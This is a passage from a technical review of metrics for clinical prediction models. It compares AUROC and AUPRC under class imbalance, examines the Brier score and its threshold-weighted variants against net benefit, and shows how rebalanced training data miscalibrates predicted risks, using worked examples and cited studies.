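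Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the same point with a simulation much like Pinker's later one. When they made negative cases ten times as common, the ROC curve stayed the same, but precision at one point on it fell from about 75% to about 25%. They also reviewed 33 genomics studies with imbalanced data, of which 22 used ROC curves and only four used precision-recall curves.

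The best argument for precision-recall analysis is that when an outcome is rare, even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms, and the ROC curve does not show how many.

The argument is about how one model's results look, though, not about choosing between two models. If two models are tested on the same patients and find the same number of cancers, the one with fewer false positives has both the lower false positive rate and the higher precision, however rare the cancer is. Davis and Goadrich proved more generally that one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. The two areas can therefore rank the models differently only if the curves cross, which happens when one model is better at the top of the list of patients ranked by predicted risk and the other is better further down.

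Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. The first model has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the second has 0.875 and 0.038. A ranking that puts half of the ill patients at the very top and scatters the rest among the top three-quarters of the healthy patients gives almost the same numbers as the first model. Scattering all the ill patients among the top quarter of the healthy ones gives almost the same numbers as the second.

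This disagreement is larger when the outcome is rare, but rarity does not cause it. If there were as many ill patients as healthy ones, with both groups distributed through each model's ranking as before, the first model would still have the higher AUPRC (0.85 against 0.80) and the lower AUROC.

### A high AUROC with many missed patients

Ventura and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* that AUROC alone is insufficient when outcomes are imbalanced. They used the records of 17,018 COVID-19 patients from 41 Brazilian hospitals to build a model that predicts who will need dialysis. Of these patients, 9.5% needed it. The model's AUROC was 0.93, but at a decision threshold of 50% it missed almost two-thirds of the patients who needed dialysis.

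| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 97% | 54% |
| 20% | 70% | 91% | 45% |
| 10% | 84% | 87% | 40% |

Ventura and colleagues are right that AUROC alone is insufficient, but the model missed patients mostly because of the threshold. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if a false alarm does as much harm as a correct alarm does good. Their example is a hospital without dialysis that needs to refer patients early, which would probably accept several false alarms per case. At a threshold of 10%, the same model finds 84% of the dialysis patients, with 1.5 false alarms for each patient found. The high AUROC correctly indicated that such a threshold existed.

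A random ranking gives a flat line at the prevalence on a precision-recall plot. Ventura and colleagues also describe the curve for dialysis as close to random because it approaches the diagonal, but the model's precision in the table is between four and six times the prevalence.

When they trained their mortality model on a selected subset of the survivors, AUROC fell substantially, from 0.945 to 0.809. The share of pairs in which the model ranked a survivor as higher risk than a patient who died rose from 5.5% to 19.1%. They still criticize AUROC for barely changing when the model was badly trained, because the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, fell from 0.72 to 0.35.

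The study's results tables contain no AUPRC values. The study gives good reason to report sensitivity and PPV at a sensible threshold, but it does not show that selecting models by AUPRC would lead to better ones.

### Both areas as averages of the false positive rate

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, tackle the choice between models directly. Their first theorem writes both areas in the same form. Put the threshold at the score of each patient with the outcome in turn, and note the false positive rate (FPR) there. Then

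AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prev) × average of (FPR / share of all patients flagged)

Both averages are taken over the patients with the outcome. The second formula follows from the definition of precision. False positives make up FPR × (1 − prev) of all patients, and dividing that by the share of patients flagged gives 1 − precision.

Take eight patients, ranked from the highest score to the lowest: ill, healthy, ill, healthy, healthy, ill, healthy, healthy.

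| Rank of the ill patient | Healthy patients flagged | FPR | Share of all flagged | FPR / share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 3/8 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 6/8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.267 | | 0.444 | 0.722 |

AUROC is 1 − 0.267 = 0.733. AUPRC is 1 − 5/8 × 0.444 = 0.722, which matches the average precision in the last column.

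By the theorem, AUROC and AUPRC both count each ill patient once, and healthy patients affect either metric only through the false positive rate. This answers a common objection to AUROC. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced data, warns that the abundant normal cases may dominate AUROC, whereas AUPRC focuses on the rare ones. The formulas differ because AUPRC also divides the false positive rate by the share of patients flagged (and multiplies by 1 − prev, which is the same for every model). That share is small near the top of the list, so AUPRC falls more when a healthy patient outranks an ill patient there.

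*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* justifies using AUPRC partly on the grounds that AUPRC penalises false positives more heavily than AUROC does in imbalanced data. The penalties are larger, but the choice of model depends only on their sizes relative to one another, since doubling all of them would leave the models in the same order.

### Which ranking mistakes count most

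The second theorem of McDermott and colleagues is about the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. They define a mistake as a healthy patient ranked directly above an ill one, and correct it by swapping the two. The eight-patient ranking has two mistakes, one at ranks 2 and 3 and one at ranks 5 and 6.

| | Ranks of the ill patients | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 1, 3, 6 | 0.733 | 0.722 |
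| Upper mistake corrected | 1, 2, 6 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Lower mistake corrected | 1, 3, 5 | 0.800 | 0.756 |

Each correction puts one more of the 15 pairs in the right order, so each raises AUROC by 1/15. Correcting the upper mistake raises AUPRC by 0.111, while correcting the lower one raises it by 0.033. According to the theorem, every correction raises AUROC by the same amount, but a correction at a higher score always raises AUPRC by more.

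Adding 92 healthy patients to the bottom of the list lowers the share who are ill to 3%. The gains in AUPRC stay at 0.111 and 0.033, because every new patient scores below every ill one. Both gains in AUROC shrink to 0.003 but remain equal. Rarity can therefore make differences in AUROC look tiny, as Davis and Goadrich observed, but it does not make AUROC favour one correction over the other.

The part of the theorem about AUPRC has exceptions that McDermott and colleagues do not mention. For average precision, the gain from a correction is

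precision at the ill patient / (number of patients ranked above × number of ill patients)

with both the precision and the ranks taken before the swap. If precision is higher further down the list, a lower mistake can therefore be worth more. In the ranking of four healthy patients, two ill, one healthy and one ill, correcting the upper mistake raises AUPRC by 0.0167 and correcting the lower one raises it by 0.0179. Such rankings are unusual, because a useful model puts most of its false positives further down. The theorem holds whenever precision does not rise from one mistake to the next one down.

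### Two groups with different prevalence

The third theorem applies this to fairness. If the outcome is much rarer in one of two patient groups and the model is calibrated in that group, few of its patients can have a high predicted risk. At a prevalence of 1%, at most 2% of the group can have a predicted risk of 50% or more, because at least half of those patients will have the outcome. At a prevalence of 5%, the limit is 10%.

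The patients at the top of the combined list therefore come mostly from the higher-prevalence group, as do those involved in the mistakes that most affect AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues prove that as prevalence in the other group approaches zero, the correction that would raise AUPRC most is almost certain to involve two patients from the higher-prevalence group. A developer who selects models by AUPRC would then tend to pick those that improved for that group.

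The theorem describes a limit, so it does not show how strong the effect is when one group has, say, five times the prevalence of the other. McDermott and colleagues simulated that case with groups at 5% and 1% prevalence and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, with 200 patients per group, they corrected one mistake at each of 50 steps, always choosing the one that most improved the selected measure. In a more realistic version, with 100 patients per group, they shuffled all the scores by up to three places, kept the best of 15 shuffles and repeated this 25 times. They ran each version on 20 random data sets.

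Optimising AUROC improved both groups about equally. Optimising AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the shuffling version the ranking within the 1% group became worse than at the start. However, 100 patients at 1% prevalence include about one ill patient, so the 1% group's AUROC in each run depended on where that patient ranked.

AUROC also gives more weight to the higher-prevalence group, because it counts every pair of an ill and a healthy patient equally and that group supplies more pairs. If the 5% group and the 1% group are the same size, the 5% group contains almost five times as many of these pairs. Raising the AUROC within the 5% group by 0.10 would therefore raise the overall AUROC almost five times as much as the same increase within the 1% group.

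McDermott and colleagues then compared groups by sex and by race in four public data sets, only one of them medical. The table shows the prevalence in the higher and lower group, then the ratio of the two.

| Data set | Outcome | By sex | Ratio | By race | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Income above $50,000 | 30.1%, 10.7% | 2.81 | 24.6%, 12.2% | 2.02 |
| compas | Reoffending within two years | 52.0%, 39.4% | 1.32 | 55.4%, 42.3% | 1.31 |
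| lsac | Passing the bar exam | 96.0%, 95.0% | 1.01 | 96.5%, 77.2% | 1.25 |
| mimic | Death in intensive care | 12.5%, 11.9% | 1.05 | 13.9%, 9.3% | 1.49 |

They trained many XGBoost models, which combine small decision trees, and weighted the groups differently so that some models favoured one group and some the other. For each model, they calculated the gap in AUROC between the groups on test data. They then checked whether models with a higher overall AUPRC tended to have a larger gap in favour of the higher-prevalence group, and whether this link was stronger for overall AUPRC than for overall AUROC.

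Results were mixed where the ratio was low. Where it was higher, AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than AUROC did, and the effect grew with the ratio across the eight comparisons (rank correlation 0.905). This fits the theorem, but only the income data have a ratio of 2 or more, and no group has a prevalence below 9%. We therefore can't tell from these data how much harm AUPRC does when a hospital predicts a rare outcome.

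### How the claim spread

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better under class imbalance. A keyword search reduced the main collection to 8,244 papers that mention both AUROC and AUPRC. The language models GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 Turbo screened these, and the researchers read the remaining papers and added others from a manual search. They found 424 papers that make or repeat the claim.

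Of these papers, 167 cite no source for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that never make it. The most cited source, with 144 citations, is Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but did not say that the area under it should replace AUROC. The distinction matters because only the curve shows performance at a single threshold. Richardson and colleagues also trace the belief to an aside that Davis and Goadrich did not support with an experiment.

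Recent publications still give this advice. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, says AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), advising radiologists in *ESR Essentials* on behalf of the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, consider AUPRC far more informative at low prevalence because the many true negatives can make AUROC "misleadingly high". Some researchers also follow the advice when selecting models. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) reports keeping the classifier with the highest AUPRC on validation data because many of the target abnormalities were rare.

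Van Calster and colleagues do not consider AUROC misleading. They argue that it is usually higher than AUPRC for rare outcomes because the two measure different things, and that a model with a high AUROC may be useless whether the outcome is rare or common. McDermott and colleagues add that only the ranking of the models matters when choosing between them, so it is irrelevant how high the values are. Squaring AUROC, for example, would lower the values without changing the ranking.

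### Choosing a model when treatment places are limited

AUPRC is easier to defend when only the highest-scoring cases matter. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that checking every flagged case can take too much time and money, so users often look only at those with the highest scores. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC. The first performs better among the highest scores and has the higher AUPRC in both balanced and imbalanced data. The table gives the figures implied by their score distributions for 1,000 ill and 10,000 healthy patients.

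| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ill patients among the top 200 | 188 | 56 |
| Patients to flag to find 95% of the ill | 9,095 | 6,221 |

The first classifier is better for a clinic with 200 places, but comparing AUROCs would not have shown this. The second is better for a screening programme that wants to miss almost nobody, because it needs almost 3,000 fewer follow-up tests. Choosing by AUPRC would have given the programme the wrong classifier. The outcome is equally rare in both cases, so rarity cannot determine which measure is better.

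Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar conflict in real data when they compared several programs that searched 13,555 candidates for 111 known genes of a certain type. The program with the highest AUROC (0.886) had an AUPRC of 0.054, while another had a lower AUROC (0.772) but a higher AUPRC (0.106). A laboratory that can test only a few candidates would probably do better with the second program.

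McDermott and colleagues' advice mostly follows this logic. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for costly drug experiments. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, for allocating scarce treatment fairly among groups, and for early cancer screening, where the important mistakes are at low scores. For screening, AUROC is better than AUPRC but still flawed, because it gives mistakes at low scores the same weight as other mistakes when they should have more, and it rates the two classifiers in the table as equal.

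Van Calster and colleagues object to AUPRC even when places are limited. They argue that it leaves out true negatives, has no clear interpretation, and mixes discrimination with clinical usefulness. The point about true negatives is weaker than it sounds, because the numbers of ill and healthy patients in any one data set are fixed, so anyone who knows the true and false positives can work out the true negatives. McDermott and colleagues reject the same argument when defenders of AUPRC use it.

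The objection about mixing is stronger. AUPRC gives extra weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, as if they were more harmful. The size of that weight comes from how many patients the model flags, not from a doctor's judgment of the harm to patients.

Richardson and colleagues suggest the partial AUROC as an alternative for people who care about the top of the list. It covers only the part of the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%. In their simulations, it distinguished between classifiers like the two in the table and stayed the same when prevalence changed. Van Calster and colleagues reject this measure too, because the false positive rate that a hospital can tolerate depends on prevalence and the model's sensitivity, so no fixed limit suits every setting.

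*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for tasks where the share of alarms that are false must stay below a limit. AUROC does not control that share. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, but the user needs the highest sensitivity at an acceptable precision.

A clinic with 200 places can compare models without using the area under either curve by counting how many of each model's 200 highest-risk patients have the outcome.

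## Diagnostic tests that the Brier score ranks in the wrong order

Neither AUROC nor AUPRC depends on whether a model's predicted risks are correct. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, depends on both how well a model ranks patients and how accurate its predicted risks are, so it is an obvious candidate for choosing between two models. Researchers have also used it to choose between tests that give only a positive or negative result. Assel and colleagues cite a study of Zika virus in which a test with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity, even though the second test misses about seven in ten infections.

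### What the Brier score is made of

In 1973 Murphy published a way to split the score into three parts. Sort the patients into groups with the same predicted risk. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance

Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's predicted risk and the share of the group who have the outcome, averaged over all patients. Resolution is the squared gap between that share and the prevalence, averaged in the same way. It is large when the model separates patients who are likely to have the outcome from those who are not. Outcome variance is prev × (1 − prev), so it depends only on the patients. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) explain in *Weighted Brier Score* that the split is exact if the model gives out only a few different risks, and close enough if researchers group similar risks together.

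In the example of the two clinics, smokers have a 30% risk of lung disease and everyone else has a 5% risk. The model predicts exactly these risks.

| | Half smoke | One in ten smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0156 | 0.0056 |
| Outcome variance | 0.1444 | 0.0694 |
| Brier score | 0.1288 | 0.0638 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.11 | 0.08 |

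The Brier score is twice as good at the second clinic, although the model is perfectly calibrated at both and its AUROC is lower at the second (0.66 against 0.72). The improvement comes entirely from the outcome variance, which falls by more than the score does, while resolution is worse at the second clinic. Even a model that doubled every risk, to 60% and 10%, would score 0.075 at the second clinic, which is better than the correct model's score at the first.

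When models are compared on the same patients, the outcome variance is the same for all of them, and the Brier score works as Brier intended. The true risks have the best expected score and no other set of risks can tie with them, so statisticians call it strictly proper. According to Van Calster and colleagues, net benefit is proper in the weaker sense that other risks can tie with the true ones but not beat them. At a 10% threshold, the doctor treats a patient whether the model gives a risk of 40% or 90%, so net benefit is the same.

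For a patient whose true risk is p, even a prediction of exactly p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so the score depends heavily on the patients' true risks. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, points out that an error of 10 percentage points in either direction adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true risk. Replacing a patient whose true risk is 10% with one whose true risk is 20% adds 0.07, even if both predictions equal the true risk.

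### How far the scaled score helps

Because giving everyone the prevalence scores 0.25 at 50% prevalence but 0.0099 at 1%, a raw score of 0.05 would be excellent at the first hospital and terrible at the second. (Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 preprint prints 0.09 for 1%, which is the value for 10%.) The scaled Brier score deals with this by dividing by the outcome variance:

Scaled Brier score = (resolution − miscalibration) / outcome variance

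A score of 0 now means the same thing in every population, but a score of 1 is a less useful reference point. To reach it, a model would have to predict 0% or 100% for every patient and always be right, which is impossible if the patients' true risks lie in between.

Hoessly's simulations show that even a perfect model can have a low scaled Brier score. They use the risks predicted by two models fitted to American health survey data, one for osteoporosis (7% of people) and one for smoking (26%), as the true risks. Predicting those exact risks gives a Brier score of 0.054 for osteoporosis and 0.168 for smoking. The scaled scores work out at only about 0.17 and 0.13. A reader who saw 0.13 might well look for a better model, but no model using the same information could be better.

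Matching the hospitals on prevalence doesn't solve the problem either. Hoessly simulated two populations, both with a prevalence of 50%. True risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100% in the first and lay closer to 50% in the second. Predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points had a Brier score of 0.179 in the first population, while perfect predictions of the true risks scored 0.200 in the second. The scaled scores are 0.28 and 0.20, so the worse model still ranks ahead after scaling.

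Chance adds to this in small studies. With 300 patients and evenly spread risks, the perfect model's score fell between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of simulations. Making every prediction 10 percentage points too high raised the typical score by only about 0.01. When true risks varied only between 0% and 20%, the perfect model scored worse in 6% of samples of 300 than a model that predicted the prevalence for everyone. Hoessly cites a review in which a quarter of prediction studies had about 350 patients or fewer.

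A low Brier score also does not guarantee calibration. In Hoessly's simulations, adding 10 points to every prediction gave the same score, 0.176, as adding 10 points for a random half of patients and subtracting 10 for the rest. A hospital planning for demand would expect far too many cases if it used the first set of predictions, but about the right number if it used the second.

### Two tests for a cancer that is dangerous to miss

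These problems affect comparisons between data sets. Hoessly considers comparisons on the same data meaningful because the patients are then the same for every model. Assel and colleagues argue that the Brier score can pick the wrong test even when the patients are the same.

The main example is cancer surgery. In 20% of patients the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, but leaving cancer in them leads to a recurrence. The surgeon can use test A, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, or test B, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%.

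| Per 1,000 patients | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread found | 100 | 190 |
| Spread missed | 100 | 10 |
| Nodes removed unnecessarily | 40 | 400 |
| Nodes correctly left alone | 760 | 400 |

The Brier score requires probabilities, but a yes-or-no test doesn't give any. One solution is to count a positive result as a risk of 100% and a negative result as 0%. Every wrong result then has a squared error of 1, so the Brier score equals the error rate, which is 0.14 for test A and 0.41 for test B.

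The other way is to give each result the risk that it really implies. After a positive result on test A, 100 of 140 patients have spread, or 71%. After a negative result, 100 of 860 do, or 12%. For test B, the risks are 32% and 2.4%. These risks are calibrated, so the expected squared error in each group is the risk times one minus the risk:

Test A: 0.14 × 0.714 × 0.286 + 0.86 × 0.116 × 0.884 = 0.117

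Test B: 0.59 × 0.322 × 0.678 + 0.41 × 0.0244 × 0.9756 = 0.139

Test A has the better Brier score by either method. For net benefit, Assel and colleagues use a threshold of 5%, which means that missing a case is 19 times as bad as removing nodes unnecessarily:

Test A: 0.100 − 0.040 / 19 = 0.098

Test B: 0.190 − 0.400 / 19 = 0.169

(The formula in their paper has true and false positive rates in it, which would give 0.497 and 0.924. Their published figures match the calculation here, with shares of all patients.)

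The choice can be checked without either measure. Test B finds 90 more cases than test A but leads to 360 more unnecessary removals, or four for each additional case found. A surgeon who would accept up to 19 unnecessary removals per additional case should use test B. AUROC is 0.725 for both tests, so it cannot help choose between them.

Assel and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which prevalence is 70% and the treatment is so harmful that the threshold for giving it is 80%. A specific test is the better choice here. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a higher net benefit (0.44) than one with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity (0.39), but it has a worse Brier score (0.121 compared with 0.109). In both cases, the Brier score gives too much weight to the more common outcome group, where most of the errors can occur.

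### Treating everyone, and models that are wrong in opposite directions

The surgeon could also skip the tests and remove the nodes from everyone, or from no one. Assel and colleagues include both strategies in their comparison, along with four versions of a risk model with an AUROC of 0.75. One version is calibrated. For the others, they multiplied every patient's predicted odds by about 2.7, divided them by 2.7, or divided them by 7.4, which keeps patients in the same order of risk.

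| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Test B | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, calibrated | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model, risks too high | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model, risks too low | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
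| Model, risks far too low | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |

Treating everyone has by far the worst Brier score, but at a 5% threshold it has a higher net benefit than test A and both models that underestimate risk. The calibrated model and test B have the same Brier score, but test B has a higher net benefit at all three thresholds.

The Brier score also misranks the two models that are wrong by the same factor. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, the first model predicts about 40% and the second 8%. With a treatment threshold of 5%, using the first model means operating on everyone whose true risk is above 1.9%, so some operations are unnecessary. Using the second means leaving everyone with a true risk below 12.5% untreated, including many who should have the operation. The first model does less harm at this threshold, but the second has the better Brier score. This is because low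 risks can be overestimated by more points than they can be underestimated. Most risks here are low, so the first model's predictions are typically off by 18 points and the second's by only 12.

At a 20% threshold, the two models have almost the same net benefit. The Brier score ranks them in the wrong order only if missing a case is much worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

### Whether the comparison is fair

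Net benefit gives the right answer in every one of these examples, but this is not independent evidence for it. Assel and colleagues decide which test is better by judging that missed cases are much worse than unnecessary operations, and the 5% threshold puts the same judgment into the formula, so net benefit was almost certain to agree with them. They acknowledge this, describing clinical judgment as "hardwired" into net benefit.

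The objection to the Brier score doesn't depend on net benefit. Suppose that removing the nodes were dangerous, and the surgeon would accept at most three unnecessary removals for every two cases found, a threshold of 40%. Test A would then be the better choice, because test B requires four removals for each extra case it finds. The patients, the tests and the Brier scores are the same as before, so the Brier score must rank the wrong test higher for either the safe operation or the dangerous one. The same is true of AUROC and any other measure that doesn't account for harm.

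The examples are less convincing when they treat a test result as a forecast. A negative result on test A still leaves a 12% risk. A surgeon with a threshold of 5% who knew this would remove the nodes anyway. Everyone would then have the operation, and test A's net benefit would be 0.158 instead of 0.098. Assel and colleagues use the 12% when they calculate the second version of the Brier score, but not when they calculate net benefit. Test B is still better if both calculations use it, but its lead in net benefit shrinks from 71 to 11 true positives per 1,000 patients.

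The score of 0.800 for treating everyone has a similar problem, because it is calculated as if the surgeon predicted that every patient has cancer in the nodes. A surgeon with a 5% threshold would also treat everyone after predicting a risk of only 20% for each patient, and that prediction has a Brier score of 0.16. With a 30% threshold, the same prediction would lead to treating nobody. The Brier score measures the prediction, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot rank the two strategies.

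Hoessly defends the score by arguing that a forecast can be close to the true risk without being useful, and that measures such as net benefit assess its usefulness in a second step. Hoessly accepts that the score may still disagree with common sense. If a patient's true risk is 10%, the expected score is 0.100 for a prediction of 0% and 0.1125 for a prediction of 25%, although many people would consider 25% the better answer. They would be right if the disease were dangerous, because a patient predicted to have no risk would go untreated.

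The disagreement here is smaller than the title of Assel and colleagues' paper suggests. They say they have no general objection to the Brier score and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. But they object to using it to choose which model or test doctors should use.

### An average over every threshold

The Brier score doesn't ask for a threshold, but it has thresholds built into it. To see them, start with the loss from acting on a model at threshold t:

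Decision loss = t × (FP / N) + (1 − t) × (FN / N)

This loss equals (1 − t) × (prevalence − net benefit). Millard and Flach (2025) show in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* that the loss and net benefit always pick the same model at any one threshold. At 5%, the loss is 0.097 for test A and 0.030 for test B.

Now take a patient who has the outcome and a predicted risk of 30%. The model misses this patient at every threshold above 30%, with a loss of 1 − t each time. Adding up these losses from 0.3 to 1 gives 0.7² / 2. If the patient doesn't have the outcome, the model recommends unnecessary treatment at every threshold up to 30%, with a loss of t each time, and the total is 0.3² / 2. Both are half the squared error. Over all patients,

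Brier score = 2 × average decision loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1

The result is decades old, and Zhu and colleagues use it to explain what Assel and colleagues had found by example. (Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, leave out the factor of 2, which makes no difference to the ranking of models.)

Converting each test result to the risk it implies and comparing the two tests' losses at each threshold shows where the ranking comes from. Below a threshold of 2.4%, both tests lead to treating everyone, and above 71% both lead to treating nobody. Between those thresholds, test B has the lower loss up to 20%, and test A has the lower loss above that.

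| Part of the Brier score from | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds below 20% | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Thresholds above 20% | 0.091 | 0.119 |
| All thresholds (rounded) | 0.117 | 0.139 |

Test A gets the better Brier score because the range of risk thresholds where it is better is about three times as wide. That would be a good reason to choose it if the surgeon's threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, but nobody would insist on a 60% risk before removing the nodes.

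Millard and Flach recommend plotting the loss at each threshold, which they call a Brier curve because the area under it is the Brier score. It contains much the same information as a decision curve, but it also lets readers compare differences between models across thresholds, which a decision curve doesn't because it always counts a true positive as 1 while the weight of a false positive grows with the threshold. Adding a line for the lowest loss any cut-off could achieve shows how much a hospital could gain by recalibrating the model, and at which thresholds.

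### Counting only the thresholds that matter

If irrelevant thresholds cause the problem, researchers can leave them out. In a direct reply to Assel and colleagues, Flores and colleagues do this by averaging the loss over a range that clinicians consider plausible. For a range of 5% to 20%, researchers raise every predicted risk below 5% to 5%, lower every risk above 20% to 20%, and calculate the Brier score. They then calculate a second score using the outcomes as the predictions, with 0 changed to 5% and 1 to 20%, and subtract it from the first. Dividing the difference by the width of the range, 0.15, gives the average loss.

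Test A now scores 0.16 and test B scores 0.12, so test B is ahead. Flores and colleagues reanalysed all of Assel and colleagues' examples and found that this bounded score closely followed the ranking by net benefit at 5%.

Flores and colleagues also tried it on models for breast cancer risk. Doctors can offer tamoxifen, a preventive drug, to women at high risk, and suggested risk thresholds for doing so include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The researchers compared three ordinary models with a fourth trained with a 2% threshold in mind. The fourth had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the lowest loss between 1.66% and 3%, about 18% below theirs, so a developer who relied on the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

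The choice of range still matters. For the two lymph node tests, test B has the better bounded score if the upper limit is between 20% and about 32%. With a higher limit, test A scores better, even though a surgeon with a 5% threshold should still choose test B.

Zhu and colleagues replace the hard limits with a smooth curve of weights. Their weighted Brier score multiplies the loss at each threshold by a weight, which is high for thresholds that many patients or doctors would choose and close to zero for those that hardly anyone would. They consider this more realistic than a single threshold because younger patients, for example, may accept surgery at a lower risk than older ones.

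One of their simulations has two perfectly calibrated models with the same AUROC (0.831) and the same Brier score. At a 30% threshold, however, the first model's net benefit is 0.327 and the second's is 0.384. The second model also scores clearly better when the weights are concentrated on low thresholds.

Zhu and colleagues' real data come from 1,612 men under surveillance for prostate cancer, who have repeated biopsies to check whether the disease has become more dangerous. A model could identify men who can skip the next biopsy. Zhu and colleagues assume that missing a progressing cancer is seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which puts the threshold at 12.5%. They trained one model on the actual biopsy results and another on a version with 15% of the results randomly made wrong, but gave the second model an extra simulated predictor.

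| | Trained on actual results | Trained on faulty results, extra predictor |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Observed / expected cancers | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Weighted Brier score | 0.088 | 0.096 |
| Unnecessary biopsies avoided per 100, net of missed cancers | 16 | 4 |

The second model ranks patients slightly better but overestimates their risk, so using it would let far fewer men skip a biopsy. The ordinary Brier score was also better for the first model, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance, while the difference in the weighted Brier score was unlikely to be.

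Zhu and colleagues tried two weight curves, both peaking at 12.5% but one broader than the other, and got the same ranking of their prostate models from each. They conclude that the exact weights don't matter as long as they broadly fit the clinical situation. That doesn't hold for the two lymph node tests. The narrower curve places 31% of its weight on thresholds above 20% and gives test B the better score (0.073, against 0.080 for test A). The broader curve places 44% of its weight there and gives test A a slightly better score (0.077, against 0.080 for test B).

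## Models trained on artificially balanced data

When an outcome is rare, many developers balance the training data by adding or removing patients until about half of them have the outcome. The outcome is then much more common in the training data than in practice, so the model predicts risks that are much too high for real patients. AUROC and AUPRC don't detect this error because the order of patients by predicted risk stays the same.

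Developers balance data because a model can have high accuracy without detecting the rare outcome. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a weakness of accuracy as a measure and that imbalance is not a problem in itself.

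Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the outcome. Random undersampling keeps those 50, keeps 50 of the others at random, and discards the remaining 900. Random oversampling keeps everyone and copies patients with the outcome until there are 950 of them. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates 900 artificial patients with the outcome. For each one, it takes a patient with the outcome, picks one of the five most similar patients who also have it, and places the new patient at a random point between the two. It might add a 63-year-old with a heart rate of 96 between a 60-year-old with a heart rate of 90 and a 70-year-old with a heart rate of 110.

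*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works cite the 2002 paper that introduced SMOTE. Medicine was the largest field in its random sample of SMOTE applications.

### From balanced odds to real odds

A predicted risk follows the same rule as a test result: its odds are the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Here that ratio is how much more common a patient's characteristics are among people with the outcome than among people without it. Discarding or copying patients at random changes the prevalence but not this ratio, so

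New odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

where the prevalence odds are prev / (1 − prev). They are 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 1/19 at 5%. A model trained on balanced data and used at 5% prevalence therefore gives odds that are 19 times too high.

| Risk from the balanced model | Its odds | Odds divided by 19 | Correct risk at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 1/171 | 0.6% |
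| 50% | 1 | 1/19 | 5% |
| 68% | 19/9 | 1/9 | 10% |
| 80% | 4 | 4/19 | 17% |
| 95% | 19 | 1 | 50% |

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived the relation formally in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* and tested a correction based on it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUROC.

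Class weights have much the same effect as copying patients, but add no records. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model whose developers gave each person who died a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125. This weighting multiplies the predicted odds by 124, so a predicted risk of 0.8% becomes 50%.

### The effect on each measure

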